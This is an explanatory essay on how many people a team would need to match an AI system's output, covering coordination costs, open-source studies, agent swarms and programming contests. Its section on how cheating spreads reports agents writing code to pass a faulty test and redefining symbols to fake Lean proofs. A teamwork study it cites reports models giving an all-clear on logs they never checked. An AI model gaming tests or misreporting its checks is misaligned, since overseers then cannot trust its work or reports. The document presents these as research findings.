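The sceptic's better argument is that 96 comes from a pessimistic assumption. Brent's lower limit gives 20 people for B at 50 hours, as the sceptic says. The right figure depends on where the critical path falls. If the 40 hours are a design that somebody has to finish before anybody else can start, the other 960 hours of work have to fit into the last ten hours, which takes 96 people. If they are a slow series of tests that can run alongside everything else, 20 people could be enough. *W* and *S* are the same in both cases. Westrick shows that a team that never leaves anybody idle while a step is ready takes at most twice the best possible time, but close to the critical path a small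 difference in time can mean a very large difference in people.

So if the work always fitted neatly around the critical path, the sceptic would be nearly right. Team size would equal solo time divided by the deadline, and the only other thing to know about a task would be the deadline below which no team is fast enough. That limit still matters, because the sceptic's formula gives 20 people for task A with a 50-hour deadline, which no team of any size could meet.

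Real teams also have to explain, check and merge their work, which increases *F* and makes the equivalent team larger than the sceptic's formula gives. *F* can also be negative, because someone working alone on a varied project has to learn parts of it from scratch, while a team can give each part to someone who already knows how to do it. If specialists needed only 500 hours in total for task B, with the same 40-hour critical path, then 8 of them could finish in 100 hours, rather than the 10 people the sceptic would expect.

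Some projects, such as designing a smartphone, require more skills than one person could learn in a working life. There is then no sensible estimate of how long one person would take, so we can't find the team size by dividing that time by the deadline. But we can still ask how many people would be needed to match an AI that designed a smartphone in a year.

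## What does it cost to coordinate people?

How much work a team of a given size can do depends on how much time its members spend coordinating with one another. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book about managing software projects, Fred Brooks wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a claim known as Brooks's law. New people have to learn the project from those who already know it, and everybody then has more colleagues to keep informed.

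Brooks's law is about people who join a project late. An equivalent team would start at the beginning, but its members would still have to communicate. The blog post *Brooks' Singularity* (2006) explains how Brooks counted the communication a team needs. If everybody on a team of *n* people has to talk to everybody else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs, ten people make 45, and a hundred make 4,950. Doubling a large team roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

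### Losing 1% per colleague

Suppose each person loses 1% of their working time for every colleague, which is 24 minutes of a forty-hour week. If one person working alone produces 1 unit, a team of *n* produces

$$Q(n) = n\,\big(1 - 0.01\,(n-1)\big)$$

On a team of 20, everyone has 19 colleagues and keeps 81% of their time, so the team does the work of 16.2 people.

| Team size | Output | Added by one more person |
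|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 21.3 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 24.4 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 0 |
| 60 | 24.6 | −0.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Output peaks with 50 or 51 people, who together produce as much as 25.5 people working separately. If an AI produces as much as 16.2 people working separately, its equivalent team is 20 people. A team of 81 would also produce 16.2, which is why the definition uses the smallest team. An AI that produces more than 25.5 has no equivalent team under this model, even if every step of the work could be done at the same time and the critical path didn't rule one out.

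The 1% figure is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.5% per colleague, 18 people could match the output of 16.2. At 2%, no team of any size could, because output would never exceed 13.

The model also assumes that everybody talks to everybody, which large organisations avoid by splitting into smaller teams. Suppose a hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams. The leaders have 18 colleagues each and everyone else has nine, so together they do the work of 90.1 people, compared with 1 if everybody talked to everybody. No team in which everybody talked to everybody could match an AI that did the work of 60 people, but 70 people in teams of ten could. This works only if the job divides cleanly enough for the leaders to handle all the coordination between teams.

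Working alone also has drawbacks. *Brooks' Singularity* mentions that a solo programmer has nobody to keep them motivated or notice when they are going in a bad direction. The second or third person on a project may therefore add more than one person's output, an effect the 1% model doesn't include.

### How much time can extra people save?

In a 2006 book, Steve McConnell compared several published studies and cost models of software projects. Each starts from a nominal project, meaning the combination of staff and schedule that the estimate finds to be best. Spending more on staff can shorten that schedule, but by no more than 25% in any of the studies and models. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer, citing McConnell's book in Communications of the ACM (2019), calls this result the Shortest Possible Schedule theorem. It goes back to early work by Barry Boehm.

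Meyer's example is a project that should take three developers a year. Nobody would expect 36 developers to finish it in a month. Under the 25% rule, no number of developers could finish it in less than nine months. The work comes to 36 person-months, so finishing in nine months would take at least four people and probably more, though McConnell's sources disagree about how many more. An AI that delivered the same software in six months would have no equivalent human team.

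Meyer thinks Brooks's law describes bad management, and that a competent manager can use extra people to finish sooner and would be foolish not to. But his own rule only allows deadlines between 75% and 100% of the nominal schedule, so there will usually be no equivalent team for an AI that works much faster than people. For deadlines longer than the nominal one, the studies disagree on whether a smaller team would cost less in total.

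Meyer calls the 25% limit a universal constant of software engineering, which seems too strong. It is a pattern in how organisations ran projects up to 2006, and it depends on the nominal estimate. A company whose estimates include a lot of slack could presumably cut its schedule by more than 25%.

### Open-source teams

Anyone can contribute to an open-source program, and the project keeps a public record of every change, or commit, with its author and date. Researchers can therefore compare team size with output across many projects. Two groups from ETH Zurich did this and reached opposite conclusions.

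Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits in each with the number of active contributors. On average, output grew as the number of people to the power of 4/3, so twice as many people produced about 2.5 times as much. For the Apache web server, the exponent was about 1.5, so doubling the group multiplied output by 2.8.

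They offer two explanations. Contributions may prompt other contributions, for example when somebody fixes a bug in a colleague's new code. Alternatively, a few people do most of the work in open source, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If the second explanation is right, the extra output comes from a few exceptional people, and a manager who doubled a team by hiring more people of ordinary skill should not expect 2.5 times the output.

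Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer then studied 58 popular projects, all with more than 50 contributors. They counted anyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a team member, and they measured output by how many characters people changed. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that this output per team member fell as team size to the power of −0.86, so doubling the team would increase total output by only about 10%. The relationship was loose, with team size accounting for about a quarter of the variation.

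Maillart and Sornette replied that both results could be true, because theirs held only up to about 30 to 50 people working at once and Scholtes and colleagues had looked only at large projects. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this explanation by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. They still found more than proportional growth in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects using Sornette's method, and less than proportional growth in 130 of Sornette's 159 projects using Scholtes's method. The choice of method seems to have mattered more than the choice of projects, though the projects made some difference.

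Gut and Goldman found a problem with each method. They could reproduce Sornette and colleagues' results only by discarding every period in which the link between people and output was not strongly significant. This removes periods in which extra people made little difference. Including the discarded periods lowered the exponents by about 15% on average. That would reduce an exponent of 4/3 to about 1.14, and the gain from doubling a group from 2.5 times to 2.2.

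Scholtes's method is sensitive to a project's first months. Developers often write a lot of code privately, then upload it when they open the project to the public. The team is small at that point, so the upload makes small teams look extremely productive. When Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days, the number of projects with more than proportional growth rose from 29 to 76. Even with both corrections, the two methods disagreed widely when applied to all the projects.

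The different time periods may explain some of what remains. Shortly before a release, more people are likely to be active and each is likely to do more. Counting people and commits over the same five days would then show a strong link between them, even if having more colleagues didn't make anyone more productive. Counting everyone who contributed in the past 295 days has the opposite weakness, because it includes people who fixed one small thing months ago.

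The largest of these studies supports Scholtes, who is one of its authors. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) chose 201 projects to span 2 to 1,711 contributors and measured output in eight ways. In teams twice as large, the average member produced 22 to 30% less, so total output was 40 to 56% higher. These figures control for how many colleagues' code members edit and what share of their edits are to other people's code. Members produced much less in teams where people mostly edited other people's code, as one would expect if understanding a colleague's work takes time.

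But team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person, which differed by a factor of up to 10,000, especially among small teams. The study also compares different projects, so it doesn't show what would happen if a particular project added people. Large open-source projects probably attract more occasional contributors, who would lower the average even if coordination took no effort. But when Scholtes and colleagues excluded people who had contributed only once, output per member still fell as teams grew.

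Evidence from companies is less clear. Gut and Goldman mention that Boehm found falling returns to team size in his work on COCOMO II, a model for estimating software costs. They also describe a study by Lavazza and colleagues, who used industry data and in most cases couldn't establish whether productivity rose or fell with scale.

Another difficulty is deciding whom to count. Murić and colleagues, whose work Gut and Goldman also summarise, calculate an effective team size from each member's share of the work, *f*ᵢ:

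$$n_{\text{eff}} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i f_i \log_2 f_i$$

If ten people each do a tenth of the work, the effective team size is ten, but if one person does 91% and the other nine do 1% each, it is about 1.6. Someone who matched an AI's output to the second team's could therefore report a team of ten or a team of one or two. In projects with fewer than 20 contributors, productivity was higher when a few people did most of the work.

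### Programming in short shifts

In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for an experiment that used an extreme version of the short shifts in Greenblatt's decomposed time horizon. Each person had ten minutes to work on a problem before a new person took over the code and a shared page of notes. The problems were mathematical puzzles that require a computer program to solve, and each would have taken one programmer from the group about 20 to 90 minutes alone.

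The volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Forty-one people worked on one problem in turn without solving it. A mistake in one line of their program probably caused the failure, and nobody could find it in ten minutes. On other problems, a newcomer might open ten pages of notes and run out of time while reading them. One volunteer felt they had made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

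This was an exploratory experiment, and the organisers did not rigorously compare the relays with people working alone. The players had little practice, and they spread themselves over so many problems that only 25 of the relays had more than five people. The longest relay used less than seven hours of labour, while Greenblatt's definition allows about 100 times the normal amount, or about 33 hours even for a 20-minute problem. So the experiment doesn't show whether people on ten-minute shifts could solve such problems with that much labour.

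Short shifts worked much better when somebody had divided the job in advance. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers write parts of a program for an online shop. Fourteen worked alone with their usual tools. The others formed two crowds of seven, whose members worked at the same time on microtasks of up to 15 minutes. In each microtask, a developer saw one function and a description of what it should do, then either added and tested one behaviour or reviewed somebody else's addition.

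Everybody had 205 minutes to implement 39 behaviours. People working alone got 5.28 right on average, and the crowds got 29.5, so seven people did about 5.6 times as much as one. That is 20% less per person, although Aghayi and LaToza give 25%, based on rounded hourly rates. Reviewers who didn't know which group had written the code saw no significant difference in quality. Crowd members redid a lot of each other's work, and only 54% of the code they submitted was still there at the end.

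A 20% loss with six colleagues is about 3.4% per colleague. If the loss kept growing by 3.4 percentage points with each additional colleague, output would peak at about 15 people, who would do the work of eight. This estimate extrapolates from only two crowds, so it is little more than a guess. The loss could also be larger than it looks, because the people working alone had to set up the software and find their way around the code, which the crowds mostly avoided.

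The experiment did not count the work of preparing the microtasks either. In an industrial project that Aghayi and LaToza also studied, a designer and an engineer prepared for two weeks before six people built a web application over the next four. Any team would have needed some of that design work, so only part of the preparation came from dividing the job. But the project supports Cotra's point that somebody has to divide the work. Dividing a job can also produce many pieces. George Mason University's *Microtask Programming* describes a trial in which a small crowd needed 350 microtasks to write the 13 functions of a simple to-do list program, which had four defects.

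Individual skill made an even bigger difference than the microtasks. Developers working alone completed between 0.3 and 3.5 behaviours an hour, while a crowd of seven completed about 8.6. It would take two or three copies of the fastest developer, or 29 of the slowest, to match the crowd if the copies did not have to coordinate.

### Teams that use AI

The people in an equivalent team might use AI, which could change the team's size considerably. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) proposes a model in which people each direct AI agents and a task is a long list of decisions. The AI can make the routine decisions, but people have to make the ones it cannot predict from what it already knows, check its work, and correct its mistakes. In this model, human effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the task, and a better AI only reduces the effort per decision.

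For a team of *n* people, the time to finish is

$$T(n) = \frac{cE}{n} + \beta n + \gamma\tau n$$

Here *E* is the number of decisions and *c* is the human effort each one takes. The next term is the cost of keeping people in agreement, which grows with the team. The last is the cost of fitting their output together. It also grows with τ, the number of times more each person produces with AI, because there is more output to fit together. The team that finishes soonest has

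$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{cE}{\beta + \gamma\tau}}$$

people. For a task of 5,000 decisions, Liang gets these results:

| AI help | Effort per decision | Fastest team | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100 people | 100 |
| 2 times the output per person | 0.5 | 59.8 | 83.7 |
| 5 times | 0.2 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 18.3 | 54.8 |

Liang chose the values behind this table rather than measuring them in real teams. The conclusion that better AI makes the best team smaller follows largely from the assumption that each decision takes less human effort with better AI. If combining the AI's output took no effort, the best team would still shrink from 100 people to 32. The extra effort of combining it accounts for the further fall to 18. Liang also says the model would break down if agents could learn as they worked on a task, since fewer and fewer decisions would be new to them.

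The model is still useful for showing how much the comparison depends on the people's tools. Suppose an AI system working on its own finishes this task in 100 units of time. Without AI, a team would need exactly 100 people to match that time, and no team of any size could be faster. With the best AI help in the table, six people would be enough.

### How many people is one output worth?

Suppose an AI produces two or five times as much as a particular ten-person team in the same period. The size of the equivalent human team depends on how output grows with team size. The table uses the findings from open source, the 1% model in which everybody talks to everybody, and the assumption that output is proportional to team size.

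| How output grows with team size | Twice the output of ten people | Five times the output of ten people |
|---|---|---|
| To the power of 4/3, as Sornette and colleagues found | 17 people | 34 people |
| In proportion | 20 | 50 |
| Each person loses 1% per colleague | 24 | none |
| Output per person falls 22% with each doubling, the low end for Gote and colleagues | 30 | 123 |
| Output per person falls 30% with each doubling, the high end | 42 | 276 |

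For twice the output, the largest team in the table is about two and a half times the size of the smallest. That ratio rises to eight for five times the output, where the 1% model has no equivalent team. Under the steepest decline that Scholtes and colleagues found, five times the output would require nearly a million people. That decline seems very unlikely to reflect how much output an ordinary paid team loses to coordination.

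The rows also use different headcounts. Sornette and colleagues count people active in the same five days, while Gote and colleagues count everyone who contributed over 42 weeks. A company would normally hire people to work on the project throughout, so Gote's figures probably overstate how many it would need. The 4/3 exponent probably understates the number, because of the discarded periods and the role of exceptional contributors. If the work divides well, 50 to 120 skilled people seems a reasonable guess for producing five times the output of ten, but the evidence doesn't rule out numbers well outside that range.

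## What do many AI agents gain by working together?

Agents that work together have to divide the job, tell one another what they have found and merge the results, as people do. Many agents working on one goal at the same time form an agent swarm. A swarm can search a large area far faster than one agent, but on some tasks it does worse than a single agent with the same budget.

### How a swarm runs

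In the usual design, a lead agent receives the goal, splits it into parts, and starts a worker with written instructions for each part. The worker is often a copy of the same model. Each worker has its own context, the text the model takes into account when choosing its next step. A worker can read fifty web pages and send back one paragraph, which keeps the rest out of the lead agent's context. The lead agent checks what comes back, sends out more workers if something is missing, and combines the results.

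The drawback is that agents in a team have to compress what they know into messages, so the lead agent never sees what the workers leave out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this a coordination tax in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A single agent avoids it because it can see its whole history.

In a software swarm, each agent usually edits its own copy of the code and then opens a pull request, a proposal to add its changes to the shared version. Two requests that change the same lines conflict, and someone has to reconcile them. Some swarms have no lead agent and organise themselves on a shared forum.

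Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trains its lead agents to decide how to divide up a task instead of following a plan that a programmer wrote. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced this system as Agent Swarm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the system's limits as 100 workers and 1,500 steps, where a step is one action such as a web search. The next version, K2.6, raised the limits to 300 workers and 4,000 steps. That is about 13 steps per worker, so the largest swarms do many short jobs rather than a few long ones.

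According to Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm*, Moonshot trains only the lead agent, not the workers. Lead agents tended either to give the whole job to one worker or to create pointless subtasks. Moonshot therefore rewards the lead agent for the quality of the final result, for running work in parallel, and for the share of subtasks that the workers complete.

### How much sooner does a swarm finish?

A swarm can finish no sooner than its lead agent and the slowest worker in each round allow. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) counts these as critical steps. If the lead agent takes *N*ₘ steps, and worker *i* in round *g* takes *N*ᵍᵢ steps, then

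$$\text{total steps}=N_m+\sum_g\sum_i N_{g,i}, \qquad \text{critical steps}=N_m+\sum_g\max_i N_{g,i}$$

These are the total work and the critical path of the swarm's run, measured in steps instead of hours. Suppose the lead agent takes 10 steps and starts 20 workers at once. Nineteen of them need 15 steps each and one needs 40. The total is 335 steps and the critical path is 50, so the swarm is 6.7 times as fast as running every step in sequence. If the slow worker had also needed 15 steps, the speed-up would have been 12.4.

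Kimi's *Agent Swarm* reports that a swarm needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent in large searches. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* adds that this can reduce running time by a factor of up to 4.5. These searches may have used far fewer than 300 workers, but the saving is still modest for a system that can run hundreds.

Critical steps are also an imperfect guide to time because, as *From Delegation to Coordination* points out, they ignore slow tools, communication, and agents competing for the same resources. Comparing a swarm's critical steps with its own total steps can also be misleading. If a lead agent sends ten workers to do the same search, this comparison shows a speed-up of nearly ten, even though the workers find little more than one would alone. Moonshot avoids this problem by comparing the swarm with a separate single agent.

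*SwarmBench* (2026) measured how many workers ran at once and how much time this saved. Kimi K2.5 ran the most workers at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Extra workers had little value if they repeated one another's work or spent their time waiting.

### Is a team better than one agent with the same budget?

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In independent teams, the agents never communicated and the system simply joined their answers. In centralised teams, a lead agent directed the others and checked their work. In decentralised teams, the agents debated one another, and hybrid teams had a lead agent and some debate. They tested nine models, with teams of up to four agents.

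| Tasks | One agent's success | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Running commands in a terminal | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read news about regulation while a second searches company filings and a third looks at operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. Crafting, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third agent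 was needed.

Averaged over all six sets, teams gained little or nothing over single agents, which succeeded 46.6% of the time and needed about 7 turns per task. Independent teams succeeded 37% of the time. Centralised and decentralised teams reached 46% and 48%, but took 28 and 26 turns. Centralised teams also had about a third as many successes per token (the unit of text in which developers measure a model's use) as single agents. This is odd, because the study is supposed to have given every design the same number of tokens, so its efficiency figures are probably only a rough guide.

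Extra agents rarely helped if a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This rule was correct for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on software and terminal work. Kim, Gu and colleagues call it a practical rule for choosing a design rather than a universal principle in the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The crafting tasks were sequential and a single agent already did them well, while financial analysis was divisible and left plenty of room for improvement. Their caution seems right because six sets of tasks can't establish whether divisibility or single-agent performance matters more.

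The study's fixed budget limits what we can learn from it about equivalent team size. When four agents share one agent's budget, each gets about a quarter of it. This is a fair way to test how best to use a given amount of computing power. But a company with a deadline can pay for four full budgets, and a swarm's equivalent team size depends on what it delivers with all four. The study's models also date from 2025, and the strongest were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

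In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and centralised teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a similar number for agents that build applications, where the tokens used per agent fell until the team reached about eight agents and then rose.

A simple model shows what a minimum at eight could mean. Suppose the job itself needs *W* tokens, shared equally, and coordination needs *c* tokens for every pairing of one agent with another, or roughly *cn*² in total. Each agent then uses

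$$\frac{W}{n}+cn$$

tokens, which is lowest when *n* is the square root of *W*/*c*. If that is eight, *W* equals 64*c*. Coordination then takes up a fifth of all tokens with four agents, half with eight and four fifths with sixteen. The real costs may have a different shape, and the lowest use of tokens per agent need not give the best application or the earliest finish.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they work in pairs. She thinks the main obstacle is a lack of social intelligence rather than of coding skill.

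### Swarms of dozens of agents

Larger swarms can help when there are many places to search. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents looked for security holes in 15 open-source programs. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents and told each where in the code to look.

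With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 holes, about 13 times as many as the 21 that the independent agents found. But the swarm used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million, so it found only about three times as many per token. Around half of its finds were outside the core code that the independent agents had to search. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number per token. Most of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to have come from using more tokens and being free to choose where to look.

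Cooperation may still have helped in ways this comparison doesn't show. The agents built their own tools, specialised in different types of hole, and kept finding new holes at a roughly constant rate. Only 12 holes turned up in both searches, so running both was worthwhile. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 holes.

Agents had much more trouble when they depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours (up to 960 agent-hours) to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. All the games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Assigning roles in advance or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

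As the swarms grew, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the decline was steepest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Swarms of eighty agents opened 876 requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and left most of them unresolved. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

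Newer models are therefore getting better at combining their work, but the changes they merge are not necessarily useful. Agents that write a C compiler can check whether it compiles real programs correctly, but there is no automatic test for whether people enjoy a game. One competent developer could quite possibly have made a better game in the same 12 hours, in which case the equivalent team would have been one person, however many agents took part.

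### Are capable models good teammates?

A model that works very well alone could still work poorly in a team. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as refusing an unsafe shortcut, asking for a missing fact and taking over unfinished work. The model works in a small team where a scripted teammate creates a problem. A task counts only if the model can solve it alone when given all the facts, so a low score should reflect poor teamwork rather than a lack of skill.

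Across 17 models, the teamwork score has a correlation of 0.92 with a public index of general capability, so general capability explains 85% of the variance in teamwork scores. The models range from gpt-oss-120b, with an index of 12 and a teamwork score of 19, to Claude Opus 5.5, with 58 and 71. Such a wide range makes a strong correlation more likely.

The index is much less useful for predicting teamwork among the best models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 are within a point of each other on the index, but Argon scores 11 points higher for teamwork. The three models with the highest index, all Claude models, score between 65 and 71 for teamwork, while the next three, from OpenAI and Google, score between 74 and 77. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* found no link between capability and cooperation among eight models, even though helping had no downside for them and they were instructed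 to help.

Wu and colleagues also separated the effect of working in a team from the effect of a difficult colleague. The strongest models lost only about 3 points when everybody behaved well, and another 25 when the scripted colleague caused trouble. The tasks divide among the team facts that a model working alone would have had, so they measure the losses from teamwork rather than any gains.

Those losses can grow with the team. In one coding task, the model had to check its teammates' work logs for misconduct, and one teammate had deleted the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 sometimes checked only some of the logs, missed the deletion, and still gave an all-clear for every log. This never happened with one or four teammates, but it happened in 21% of runs with eight and 74% with sixteen. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol checked all sixteen logs every time, so the failure is not inevitable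 in larger teams. But a lead agent that behaves like the Claude models could turn a large swarm's work into a confident but wrong report.

Agents can also fail to pass on what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew pointed to the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Human groups make the same mistake, because they tend to keep discussing what everybody already knows.

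### How cheating spreads

Agents that share work can learn both good and bad methods from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code and report the faulty test, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass that test.

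When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

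An AI reviewer rejected 171 out of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. The agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In the networks, the warnings held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%.

Handing the work to a new agent also seems to reduce cheating. Agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of the time after seeing an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

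Cheating was unusually likely in these experiments, because no program could pass every test without it and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But cheating also spread through a swarm of 100 Google DeepMind agents, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The agents were trying to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The swarm soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems.

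Agents can also retain cheats from an earlier agent's work. Wu and colleagues had strong models take over coding sessions in which a weaker model had cheated. In 44 of 165 sessions, the final code still contained the cheat, often after the new model had pointed out that it was wrong. This is a particular risk for projects that pass from one agent to the next in short shifts.

### Why copies are worth less than independent people

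Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a game at the same moment, 18 of them each created a separate version of the code named "mvp-game-loop". In another test, each agent had to make its own impressive project. More than half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

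This matters whenever a group relies on its members making different mistakes. Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity, and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. Averaging their answers removes as much random error as averaging the answers of

$$n_{\text{ind}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. If ρ is 0.1, then 10 agents are worth 5.3 independent ones, and 100 are worth 9.2. No number of agents could be worth more than 1/ρ, or 10. The correlation of 0.1 is an invented value, but even a small one sets a low ceiling.

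Repeated attempts at a problem help only to the extent that failures are due to chance. If an agent solves half of a set of tasks and fails the rest purely by chance, five agents working separately should together solve about 97%. But METR found that GPT-5 always failed at around a third of tasks near its time horizon. Adding more copies wouldn't solve those tasks unless something made them approach the problem differently.

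People also make correlated errors, especially if they trained together or read the same books, but their backgrounds differ much more than those of identical agents. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than they did in its tests, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Mixing models is not yet a reliable remedy. In a small trial by Kim and colleagues, decentralised teams of mixed models did 2 percentage points better than teams of one strong model, but centralised mixed teams did nearly 13 points worse.

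Correlated errors do little harm when agents are only dividing up known work. If a hundred agents each read a different part of an archive, they don't need to approach the reading differently. The problem is worst when agents have to come up with ideas, vote on an answer or check their own work. For example, a reviewer that is a copy of the writer may miss the same mistakes.

### How large can a swarm usefully become?

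Large swarms are best suited to tasks with many parts, where the boundaries between parts are clear from the start and no part has to wait long for another. Searching for security holes is one example. Agents also need a way to check each result that takes little effort and is hard to fool. Greenblatt's large software projects had good tests, but the DeepMind agents' check had a loophole.

Checking the workers' results can take longer than the work itself. If a lead agent spends two steps on each report from 300 workers, checking takes 600 steps, although each worker, running in parallel, may have needed only 13. The lead agent can hand the checking to other agents, but then it has to trust them. For a large swarm to stay fast, a program usually has to do most of the checking, or the results have to be easy to combine without close reading.

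Adding agents seems to cost more than adding people, at least on small tasks. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the number of turns their teams took:

$$\text{turns}=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

According to this curve, ten agents would take three times as many turns as five to do the same task. Gote and colleagues found losses in open-source projects that imply a human team needs only 28 to 43% more labour for the same output when it doubles in size. The comparison is rough because the curve is based on averages for teams of up to four agents. A task that takes one agent seven turns is also far too small for ten, and a sensible manager would not assign ten people to an equivalent one.

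Agents may have an advantage over humans on large projects. A new agent can read a long set of notes in minutes, which avoids much of the delay behind Brooks's law. Agents that keep to their own files also avoid most conflicts, much as human organisations do when they split into small teams. But the notes have to be complete, and Anthropic's tests of group decisions suggest that agents often leave out the facts other agents need.

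Waste also matters less for agents than for people. An employer would rarely hire ten people to do the work of five, because the wages would double. If tokens are cheap enough, a developer may pay for three times as many turns to get the result a day earlier. A very inefficient swarm could therefore still be equivalent to a large human team if it delivers good work by the deadline.

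## How has AI compared with real human teams?

Contests come closest to a direct test of equivalent team size, because AI systems and human teams get the same problems and the same deadline. But the teams are usually small, so even a contest with thousands of teams compares an AI with many small teams rather than with one large team.

### The 2025 programming final

At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, 139 teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. Only completely correct programs counted. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad says the system's first answer was correct on 11 problems and the hardest took nine submissions (quoted in Willison, 2025).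 The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11. Its last correct answer came two minutes before the end (ICPC, 2025).

Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which would have put it second. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, report that it solved eight of them within 45 minutes. The St. Petersburg team had solved four by that point.

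The students also had a handicap that the AI systems did not. ICPC's *Programming Environment* describes one workstation shared by the whole team as the traditional arrangement. Three people can therefore do up to 15 hours of thinking between them, but only five hours of typing and testing. Several Gemini agents each wrote and tested their own solutions to a problem, then improved them based on all the attempts. With a computer each, the St. Petersburg students might have finished their 11 problems sooner and had more time for the twelfth.

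OpenAI's system solved one more problem than the best human team, three students from St. Petersburg. No human team solved that problem, which was about sending liquid through a network of ducts. All 139 teams together, or 417 students, therefore solved the same 11 problems as the St. Petersburg team, so the system's one-problem lead over that team doesn't show that it was worth only slightly more than three people.

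OpenAI's system did better than any team of three in the final, but this doesn't prove that 417 people working together could not have matched it. The teams worked separately, and most of them spent their time on the same easier problems. A coordinated group could have put its best mathematicians on the ducts problem for the full five hours.

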